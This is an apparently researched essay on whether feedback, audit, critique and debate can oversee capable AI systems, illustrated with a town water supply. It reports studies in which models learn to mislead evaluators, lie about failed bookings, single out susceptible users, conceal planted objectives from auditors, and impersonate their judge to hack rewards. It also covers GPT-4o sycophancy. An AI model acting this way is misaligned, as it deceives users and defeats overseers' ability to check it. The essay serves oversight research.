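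The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was much easier to find. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect training signal was the cause.

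Researchers have since challenged the claim that these results came from ordinary RLHF. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site where researchers discuss machine-learning papers, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the question-answering experiment. They report that the training code had cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. An AI model estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct. Since the system also usually lacked the information to answer correctly, training could improve little beyond how convincing its answers sounded.

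Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the system and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They had treated such a fall as the sign that the system was exploiting the reward model. This test would not detect a system that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also report that Wen's team said it left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators also have limited time and information.

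The criticism seriously weakens the study as evidence about normal RLHF, but the human verdicts still show that people can get worse at judging a model after this kind of training. Neither study tests a system that has the correct answer when its evaluator doesn't. Wen's system usually lacked the answer too, and Chandna and colleagues restored the evaluator's ability to check. Their result fits the water example, in which training favours the more competent honest system if people can check enough of what it does.

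### When only a few users are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from users rather than paid raters. The users were simulated by language models and rated the chatbot with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

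In another setting, users described personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful choices. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

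Suppose a chatbot's encouragement raises approval by 40 percentage points among the susceptible 2% of users and lowers it by 40 points among the other 98%. If the chatbot encouraged everyone, average approval would fall by 38.4 points and training would discourage the behaviour. If it encouraged only susceptible users, average approval would rise by 0.8 points. Training would then favour the behaviour, and a developer watching the average would hardly see a change.

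When a system is personalised, a careful majority of users can't protect those who are easily misled. Each user rates a different conversation, so the majority's good feedback only teaches the system how to treat the majority. In a jury, or in a town that votes on its shared water supply, everyone decides the same question, so a careful majority can outvote people who are easily misled.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. In the booking setting, they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-advice setting, even when it made up as much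 as three quarters of the training data. The safety tests often missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse on them than before training.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of their users, and they acknowledge that the simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their study shows that training can lead a system to single out a susceptible minority if it can recognise them, but it doesn't show how large such minorities are. The high ratings that real users gave to conversations that distorted their beliefs suggest that some real users are susceptible.

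Paid raters are usually a safer source of feedback than users in one respect. The system has no information about individual raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. This is a problem for anyone who wants affected people to correct the system, because the personal details that make their feedback valuable also help the system learn what will please them.

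### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened in a product that the public was using. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI wrote that it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. Its early assessment was that each change might have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI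 did not publish a test of the ratings alone, so their part in it is plausible but unproven.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users in a trial rated it well. In these trials, a small number of users try a new model, and OpenAI looks at measures that include their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company was checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback it had used for training. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, a high approval rating in the trial could not have revealed it. The testers' unease was better evidence because training hadn't targeted their judgment.

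Users' feedback also exposed the mistake. The people who complained could see the flattery for themselves, and they complained through a channel that OpenAI had not used as a training target. They might not have noticed a model that flattered only a few susceptible users or lied only about things they couldn't check.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret an answer that pleased them at first, but a household that never learns about the nitrate in its water will be just as satisfied a year later.

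## Whether audit meets the same limits

A laboratory could find the nitrate that the household never notices, so a town might leave hidden outcomes to auditors and ask residents only about what they can perceive. A pessimist could reply that this division of labour breaks down once the system is capable enough, because feedback and audit share one limit:

1. Feedback and audit protect people only if they give different results for good actions and bad ones.
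2. To tell a good action from a bad one, somebody has to evaluate it.
3. Very capable systems take actions that neither laypeople nor auditors can evaluate.
4. So feedback and audit fail together, and a town that has both is no safer than a town that has one.

### Evidence without evaluation

Feedback and audits can provide evidence about an action without anyone evaluating it, as long as their results differ between good and bad actions. A resident can report brown water without assessing the pumping strategy, and an auditor can likewise lower a probe into a monitoring well. Missing paperwork can also be evidence. Suppose that 10% of changes to the water treatment are harmful, and that control logs go missing after 30% of the harmful changes and 2% of the harmless ones. A missing log then raises the probability of harm from 10% to about 63%, even if the auditor doesn't know what the system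 did.

A weaker version of the pessimist's claim seems right, that audit may miss kinds of harm nobody has recognised before. The auditor knows what a missing log means only because someone worked out which changes had done harm in past cases, and the probe is useful because people already know that a falling aquifer is bad for them. If a system caused an entirely new kind of harm, nobody would know which complaints or readings to connect with it. But a strategy that nobody understands can still do a familiar kind of harm, such as emptying the aquifer, and leave familiar evidence.

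Auditors can evaluate a capable system's actions to some extent, because they have more time than residents and can take samples. In 300 hours, the town's hydrologist could check a random 300 of the roughly 105,000 decisions the system makes each year. If 1% of decisions are harmful, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, or about ten a year, the chance is 3%. Random checks are therefore much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Residents can report even rare effects if they notice them. For example, a household whose water turns brown once in ten years can call that day.

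Even if feedback and audit each fail for some actions, they may fail for different ones, depending on what each can detect.

### How feedback and audit differ

| | Feedback from affected people | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it draws on | Effects that people notice in their own lives | Logs, tests, interviews, training data, the model's internals |
| When it happens | At any time, but usually after the effect | At set times, sometimes before release |
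| Standard | People's own, often unwritten | Written criteria |
| Access | Daily life, but not the system | Whatever the developer or the law allows |
| How others can game it | Flatter people, hide effects, make complaints costly | Behave well only during tests, narrow the criteria, withhold records |

The difference in standards matters most for unexpected harms. If the criteria list nitrate and arsenic, a laboratory can measure both precisely and never test for an industrial solvent. A resident doesn't need a list to report that the water smells of paint. But an audit can find arsenic before anyone falls ill.

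Both feedback and audits can be gamed, but a trick that works on one may not work on the other. A soothing message from the water company's chatbot may stop a resident from complaining, but it doesn't change a laboratory's nitrate reading. A system that behaves well only during scheduled tests may pass every audit and still turn the water brown the following week, when residents would notice. Audits add less protection against tricks that fool residents if auditors rely on the system's own answers, because Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfectly correct feedback can't guarantee that training produces an honest system. They also add less if the company controls both the complaint line and the records that auditors may see.

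### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Some audits look for a system's objective instead of judging its outputs one by one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users didn't want it. For example, it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

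Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. A cook could see that a recipe contained an odd ingredient, but couldn't tell from the recipe why it was there. The successful teams didn't need to be better judges of recipes than the cook, because they could search the training data and examine the model's internal calculations for signs of what it had learned.

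Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents about the supposed flaws in reward models. A developer whose model picked up an objective by accident might have no such documents.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a larger test that other researchers can repeat. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some versions with example conversations and others with documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right.

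With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, used another AI model to write many text fragments for the target to continue. The continuations could reveal what the target hid when answering as an assistant. Tools that used the target's internal calculations helped with some versions of the target, but with others they did worse than ordinary chat. Against the hardest versions, which were trained on example conversations and penalized for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

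This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, in which the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, but it suggests that access alone is not enough. In one case, a tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations in which the target grew steadily more enthusiastic. This was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that it was easy to check whether evidence supported a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

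A ready-made list of concerns could make this harder. One tool gave the investigator transcripts from a standard set of tests, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. With these, the investigator found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. It asked fewer exploratory questions of its own and often tested for problems suggested by the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

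Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, and that their main results come from a single underlying model. Ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor with ten theories would still have to find out which was true. A stronger investigator might do better, but every behaviour in the test was one the researchers could describe in a sentence. Neither study shows that auditors would recognise a harmful objective they couldn't have imagined.

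### The Post Office's Horizon system

Affected people can also find a fault that the responsible institution denies. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software, not AI. Every four or five weeks it calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, compared this with what was there. If the branch had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office could hold the sub-postmaster liable for the difference.

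Sub-postmasters could count the money even though they couldn't inspect the Horizon software. They began to complain almost as soon as the Post Office installed the first version, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The inquiry found that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although some of its employees knew or should have known otherwise. From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, including some prosecuted by other authorities, and the Post Office held thousands responsible for losses that had never occurred. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress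 for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

A group of about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. One sub-postmaster, Mr Latif, testified that he had transferred £2,000 between two terminals in his branch and that the money had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office, which had trusted him to train other sub-postmasters, replied that this couldn't have happened if he had followed the correct steps. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), accepted Latif's account. The problem Latif described closely resembled a known bug. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

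Fujitsu had evidence sub-postmasters could not have collected themselves. In 2006 one of its employees wrote that a problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". According to some internal records, engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen faults happen and ruled out user error, but Fujitsu still attributed those faults to user error.

Horizon also kept a separate store of transaction data that could help settle such disputes, but the Post Office did not always consult it. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and Fraser saw signs that the cost had discouraged some requests. At the Lepton branch, the dispute was over about £80. The sub-postmaster hired a forensic accountant, which led to a report showing that the Post Office's usual management data had been wrong. Fraser observed that if the sub-postmaster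 had paid, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't entitled to and the report would not have emerged.

The Post Office also had an outside auditor for its accounts, Ernst & Young. In March 2011 the firm raised concerns about access to Horizon, including whether Fujitsu kept the work of developers and system administrators sufficiently separate, according to a summary published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). A year later, Ernst & Young's *EY Audit Report for the year ended 25.03.2012* called the Post Office's internal controls effective but noted continuing weaknesses in IT. In a letter about that year's audit, which the inquiry released in 2024, the Ernst & Young partner Angus Grant warned against relying on the audit to show that there were no other weaknesses.

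These auditors were checking whether the company's accounts were reliable as a whole. An error of a few thousand pounds could ruin a sub-postmaster but be negligible in the accounts of a business with 11,900 branches. Grant did raise the right question with the Post Office's new chair, Alice Perkins, in 2011. The BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair was told of IT risks in 2011* reports that her note of their meeting recorded his concern as "Does it capture data accurately?" Perkins told the inquiry that she had taken this as a point about auditing the accounts and had wrongly failed to connect it with the branches.

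Officials had the auditors' findings and the sub-postmasters' complaints at the same time. *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* was written for the audit committee of Royal Mail Holdings, then the Post Office's parent company. It listed both the findings and the complaints as reasons to examine Horizon's controls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also collected another version, which introduced the complaints as "an unrelated matter".

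Horizon is strong evidence that people can give informative feedback about a system they can't inspect. But the harm was unusually noticeable, because the shortfall appeared as a sum of money that the sub-postmaster often had to pay. Complaints might not have revealed a bug that silently took a penny from every customer.

A single complaint was also ambiguous, because theft and typing mistakes can cause shortfalls too. Fraser did not decide what had caused the losses at particular branches, and pointed out that each claimant had experienced only one small part of Horizon. The general picture came from combining their accounts with Fujitsu's records and the work of two computer experts. The case also does not show that complainants are usually right when an institution disagrees with them, because mistaken complaints are much less likely to lead to a public inquiry.

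### How many harms both would miss

Suppose an audit of the water system misses 30% of harms, and feedback from residents misses 50%. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(audit misses) × P(feedback misses | audit misses)

If the misses are independent, residents overlook half of the harms that the audit misses, just as they overlook half of all harms. Out of 1,000 harms, the audit misses 300 and residents report 150 of those, so both miss the other 150, or 15% of the total. If the same causes hide harms from both, the share that both miss can be as high as 30%, in which case residents report nothing that the audit hadn't already found. The share could also be zero, if residents notice all 300 harms that the audit misses. To learn what feedback adds to its audits, a town needs to know how often residents notice the harms that auditors overlook.

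A middle case is probably more realistic. Suppose 20% of harms come from contaminants that nobody has thought to test for and nobody can taste, so both methods miss them. Among the remaining 80%, the audit misses one harm in eight and feedback misses three in eight, independently. Overall, the audit still misses 30% of harms and feedback still misses 50%, but the share missed by both rises from 15% to about 24%. Even an audit that caught all the other harms would leave the 20% undetected. To reduce that figure, the town would have to look for a new kind of evidence, for example by testing a few samples for a much wider range of chemicals.

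The town can't easily measure this overlap, because it can count only the harms that somebody found. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The town could treat the audit as one catch and residents' reports as the other. Suppose there are 100 harms, of which the audit finds 70 and residents report 50. If the misses are independent, about 35 harms will be on both lists, and the method will correctly estimate the total as 70 × 50 / 35 = 100.

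In the middle case, about 44 harms are on both lists, so the estimate is 70 × 50 / 44, or about 80. The town has found 76 harms and thinks it has missed about four, but it has missed 24. When auditors and residents miss the same harms, their lists overlap more, which can make the town far too confident that it has found almost all of them.

These calculations also assume that the town responds when *either* source reports a harm. If it responded only when both did, and their misses were independent, it would catch 35% of harms (0.7 × 0.5) and miss the other 65%. The Post Office did something similar when it trusted Horizon's data over the people who disputed it. But responding to either source means investigating more false alarms. If the audit wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes and residents complain after 20% of them, and these errors are independent, the town will have to investigate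 24% of its harmless changes. That would be manageable if investigating meant taking a water sample, but probably not if it meant shutting off the supply.

Auditors can also use complaints to decide what to test. If residents say that the water smells of paint, a laboratory has a reason to look for solvents that aren't in its criteria. This would help with the difficulty that Sheshadri and colleagues found, since residents would supply the hypothesis and auditors would check it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) makes the related argument that good oversight of AI depends on relationships among the professionals who use it, its developers and the people their decisions affect. But if auditors tested only for what residents complained about, they would miss the arsenic too. The town would still need some tests that don't depend on complaints, and auditors it had good reason to trust.

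### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people two ways to respond to an AI system. Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. People can also ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who never learns of the decision, or never connects it with a harm, is unlikely to ask. The right to an explanation does not cover systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

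Both rights were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The right to an explanation may have little practical effect until those duties apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits for developers of the most advanced AI models, under SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits become compulsory a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

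Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass without anyone examining a smaller harm that users had complained about for years. Developers must also publish a way for the public to contact them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so auditors could at least ask to see the messages they receive.

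## Whether AI-assisted critique restores people's judgement

In the AuditBench experiments, checking a guess about a model's hidden behaviour was easier than coming up with the right one. Residents may be in a similar position. Few could find the flaw in a 200-page pumping plan. But suppose the plan assumes 40 millimetres of rain in August, and an AI system shows a resident that page beside the town's rainfall records, which average 12. She can compare the two numbers in a minute, and her objection is then informative even though she still doesn't understand the plan.

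An AI system that looks for flaws in this way is a *critic*, and its value depends on how people use its objections. Suppose 10% of plans are bad, and residents without help approve all of them. The critic reports a real flaw in 60% of the bad plans and a nonexistent flaw in 20% of the good ones. One resident checks every objection and judges it correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 plans, she rejects 54 of the 100 bad ones and 18 of the 900 good ones, so a plan she rejects has a 75% chance of being bad, up from 10% before her review. Her neighbour believes every objection. He rejects 60 bad plans and 180 good ones, so a plan he rejects has only a 25% chance of being bad. He catches six more bad plans, but his rejections give the town no information beyond the critic's own objections.

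### Critique, debate and consultancy

In the best-known early experiments, by Saunders and colleagues (2022), AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and later work extended this to computer code, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). AI critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics, so critique might keep up as systems improve.

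People then need some protection from flaws that a critic has made up. In 2018 the AI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides. One system might claim that the pumping plan keeps the aquifer above its legal limit. Its opponent replies that the plan assumes too much rain. The first system points to a reserve well that would cover the shortfall, and the opponent answers that the well's licence allows only two weeks of pumping a year. The judge now only has to read the licence instead of assessing the whole plan.

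Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. A false claim about the well will conflict with the licence, the pump records or something else that an opponent can point to. If judges notice such conflicts, training a system to win debates will teach it to tell the truth, but otherwise it will learn to deceive them more effectively.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions, much as in an ordinary chatbot conversation. In many experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to contradict it. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy look artificially weak, so they let their consultant defend the answer it had produced itself.

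In early studies, debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, but the benefit shrank or disappeared when the judges could see everything the debaters saw. Debate is therefore likely to help a town more when residents have never seen some of the water system's measurements than when the company has published everything but residents have trouble understanding it.

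### What debate did for human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on subjects outside their expertise. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them and then lost interest. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words each.

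The study collected 507 human judgements across all its procedures. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Debate significantly raised the share of correct answers, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not help, as the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate can therefore correct some mistaken beliefs, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, 38 of them correctly beforehand and 53 afterwards. With a group that small, the margin of error on the final score runs from about 47% to 67%. Chance could also easily produce the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy in groups this size.

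A verdict from someone who is right 57.6% of the time multiplies the odds by about 1.4, compared with four for a complaint from the household in the first example. Before the debate, the judges were wrong 58.7% of the time, so anyone who knew that could have reversed their answers and been right slightly more often than the judges were after the debate. A town would rarely know whether its residents are usually right, so it would still benefit from a debate that made their answers right more often than wrong. But it couldn't expect the same gain as in the study, because if most residents already hold the right belief, a debate has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct beliefs to disturb.

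Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different question on the same topic after the debate, to see whether the correction had spread. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). The researchers still suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final score was close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the uncertainty interval for the difference between those two scores runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the data are compatible with a large loss as well as with full transfer.

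Combining several people's judgements worked better. A vote within small groups that gave more weight to confident members raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and an unweighted vote reached 62.5%. This is about what Condorcet's theorem would predict, since three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time produce a correct majority in 61% of cases. About 70 such judges would reach 90%, but only if they were independent, and people who have read the same debate can make the same error. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before participants talked and 62.2% afterwards.

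Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all the judges in that sample. A town could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, though it would have to pay for many referrals. At a threshold of 85, for example, only 28% of the verdicts would count as confident.

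These questions were also easier than those a capable system would raise. Each concerned a single fact, so someone could answer a question about a ban just by reading that the ban existed. A pumping plan may have a hundred parts that are individually sound but fail in combination, and this study doesn't test whether debate helps people judge such a plan. In addition, no outside expert had verified the statements.

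### AI judges and critics trained to win

Human judges could not sit through a debate about each of the 288 pump settings that the water system chooses every day, so a developer would probably have a weaker AI model judge most of the debates and use its verdicts as the training reward. Residents would then depend on that model's judgement even if they occasionally checked it.

Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same statements. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also gave panels of AI judges opposing beliefs and had them deliberate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different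 assigned backgrounds, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Diversity seems to have helped, but the models and backgrounds both varied, so their effects can't be separated.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge label answers as right or wrong. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge gave a verdict. In three of the five model combinations they tried, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, which has no critic, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two.

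The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of taking them on trust. When the critic was no better than the judge, the judge also did much less checking after the critic had spoken. With only five combinations, this pattern is plausible but not yet established. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less work.

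That study tested models without further training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that training a critic to win changes how it behaves. RLAIF replaces the human ratings in RLHF with an AI model's ratings. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

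Without a critic, the judge's ratings rose while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers trained the same model as the critic too, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. Avoiding a later collapse in accuracy mattered more than the higher peak, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

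This is the most direct evidence that critique could stop the water system from benefiting from flattery, but the result depended on a word limit. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its objections to between 50 and 150 words. They think that a critic will fool the judge unless something restrains it. The limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

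Even with the limit, the critic learned to object to almost everything. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them. When the judge was weakened, the critic made up quotations, and letting the other side reply repaired some of the damage. The same habit would make the town's critic less useful. If it objected to every plan, inventing a flaw wherever it found no real one, the careful resident would reject 58 of the 100 bad plans and 90 of the 900 good ones. A plan she rejected would then have a 39% chance of being bad, instead of 75%. Her credulous neighbour would reject every plan, so his verdict would contain no information.

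These judges were weaker than the systems they judged, but future systems may be much further ahead of their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a game and gave the players Elo scores, the chess ratings used to predict results from the difference between two players' scores. They applied this method to four games, including debate and a search for malicious code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked best for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

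One response is to check models in a chain. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues calculate how many steps give the best chance of success. Adding steps narrows the gap between models and makes each check more reliable, but it also adds chances to fail. If five steps each succeeded 90% of the time, independently, the whole chain would succeed about 59% of the time.

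### Evidence instead of verdicts

AI assistance can help people judge AI outputs, but it can also lead them to defer to the assistant instead of judging for themselves. Jain and colleagues gave human raters an AI assistant for checking whether other AI outputs were factually correct. The assistant made the raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust better matched its accuracy when it showed only search results and evidence.

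*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the extreme case, in which a persuasive explanation leads raters to defer to the assistant every time. By Blackwell's argument about scrambled records, their ratings then can't contain more information than the assistant's verdicts, so a developer who counted them as a separate human check would be counting the assistant's verdicts twice.

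Jain and colleagues also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the AI's confidence determined whose rating to use. This suits a town with few experts because people can spend their time on the cases where the AI is unsure, but it doesn't help when the AI is confident and wrong.

For the pumping plan, these results favour showing residents the rainfall records and the page about August, without a paragraph on why the plan is dangerous. But somebody still has to choose what to show residents, and an honest selection of evidence can mislead them as much as a false explanation.

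### Misleading people with true statements

A debate can end in the right verdict and still leave the judge with a distorted picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true arguments a debater uses, how it frames them or in what order it presents them. A system can use this freedom to pursue another aim. For example, it might truthfully win a debate about whether the plan protects the aquifer while choosing only examples that involve low bills. Residents would reach the right conclusion about the aquifer but would also care more about price than they did before.

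A debate opponent may not expose a slanted selection, though supporters of debate can argue that it will. An opponent rewarded for winning gains nothing by mentioning a slant that doesn't affect the verdict, and two copies of one model may slant their arguments the same way. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that biases too small to lose a debate can add up over many rounds. They propose having the opponent look for persistent deviations across rounds, which would limit a debater's freedom to slant its arguments but not remove it. Their analysis concerns an idealised form of debate, so it shows that the gap exists but not that current systems exploit it.

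### Persuasion by volume

AI systems that argue before human judges are also very good at persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The debaters shifted ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

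The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of a human reply, it made only about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, listeners were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This suggests that people don't notice false claims by themselves, which is a serious problem for the assumption behind debate.

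Hackenburg and colleagues studied a single persuader whom nobody contradicted, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Their questions were also about policy, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong. In a debate, an equally fluent opponent could point out false claims, and the persuasive power of the two sides might cancel out. But refutations are claims too, and if a judge can't tell an accurate refutation from an invented one, the second speaker only doubles the material to check.

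Limits on length seem a sensible precaution, since they removed AI's advantage over people here and kept Kenton and colleagues' critic from overwhelming its judge. A town could also ask for people's opinions some time after the argument. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a rating at the end of a conversation would have mostly measured persuasion that later wore off.

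### Judging one claim at a time

A person facing 37 claims can at least check one properly. Some researchers therefore want people to judge single claims instead of whole answers. For the pumping plan, a resident would answer a question such as "Does the licence for the reserve well allow more than two weeks of pumping?", and a fixed rule would combine the responses into a verdict on the plan.

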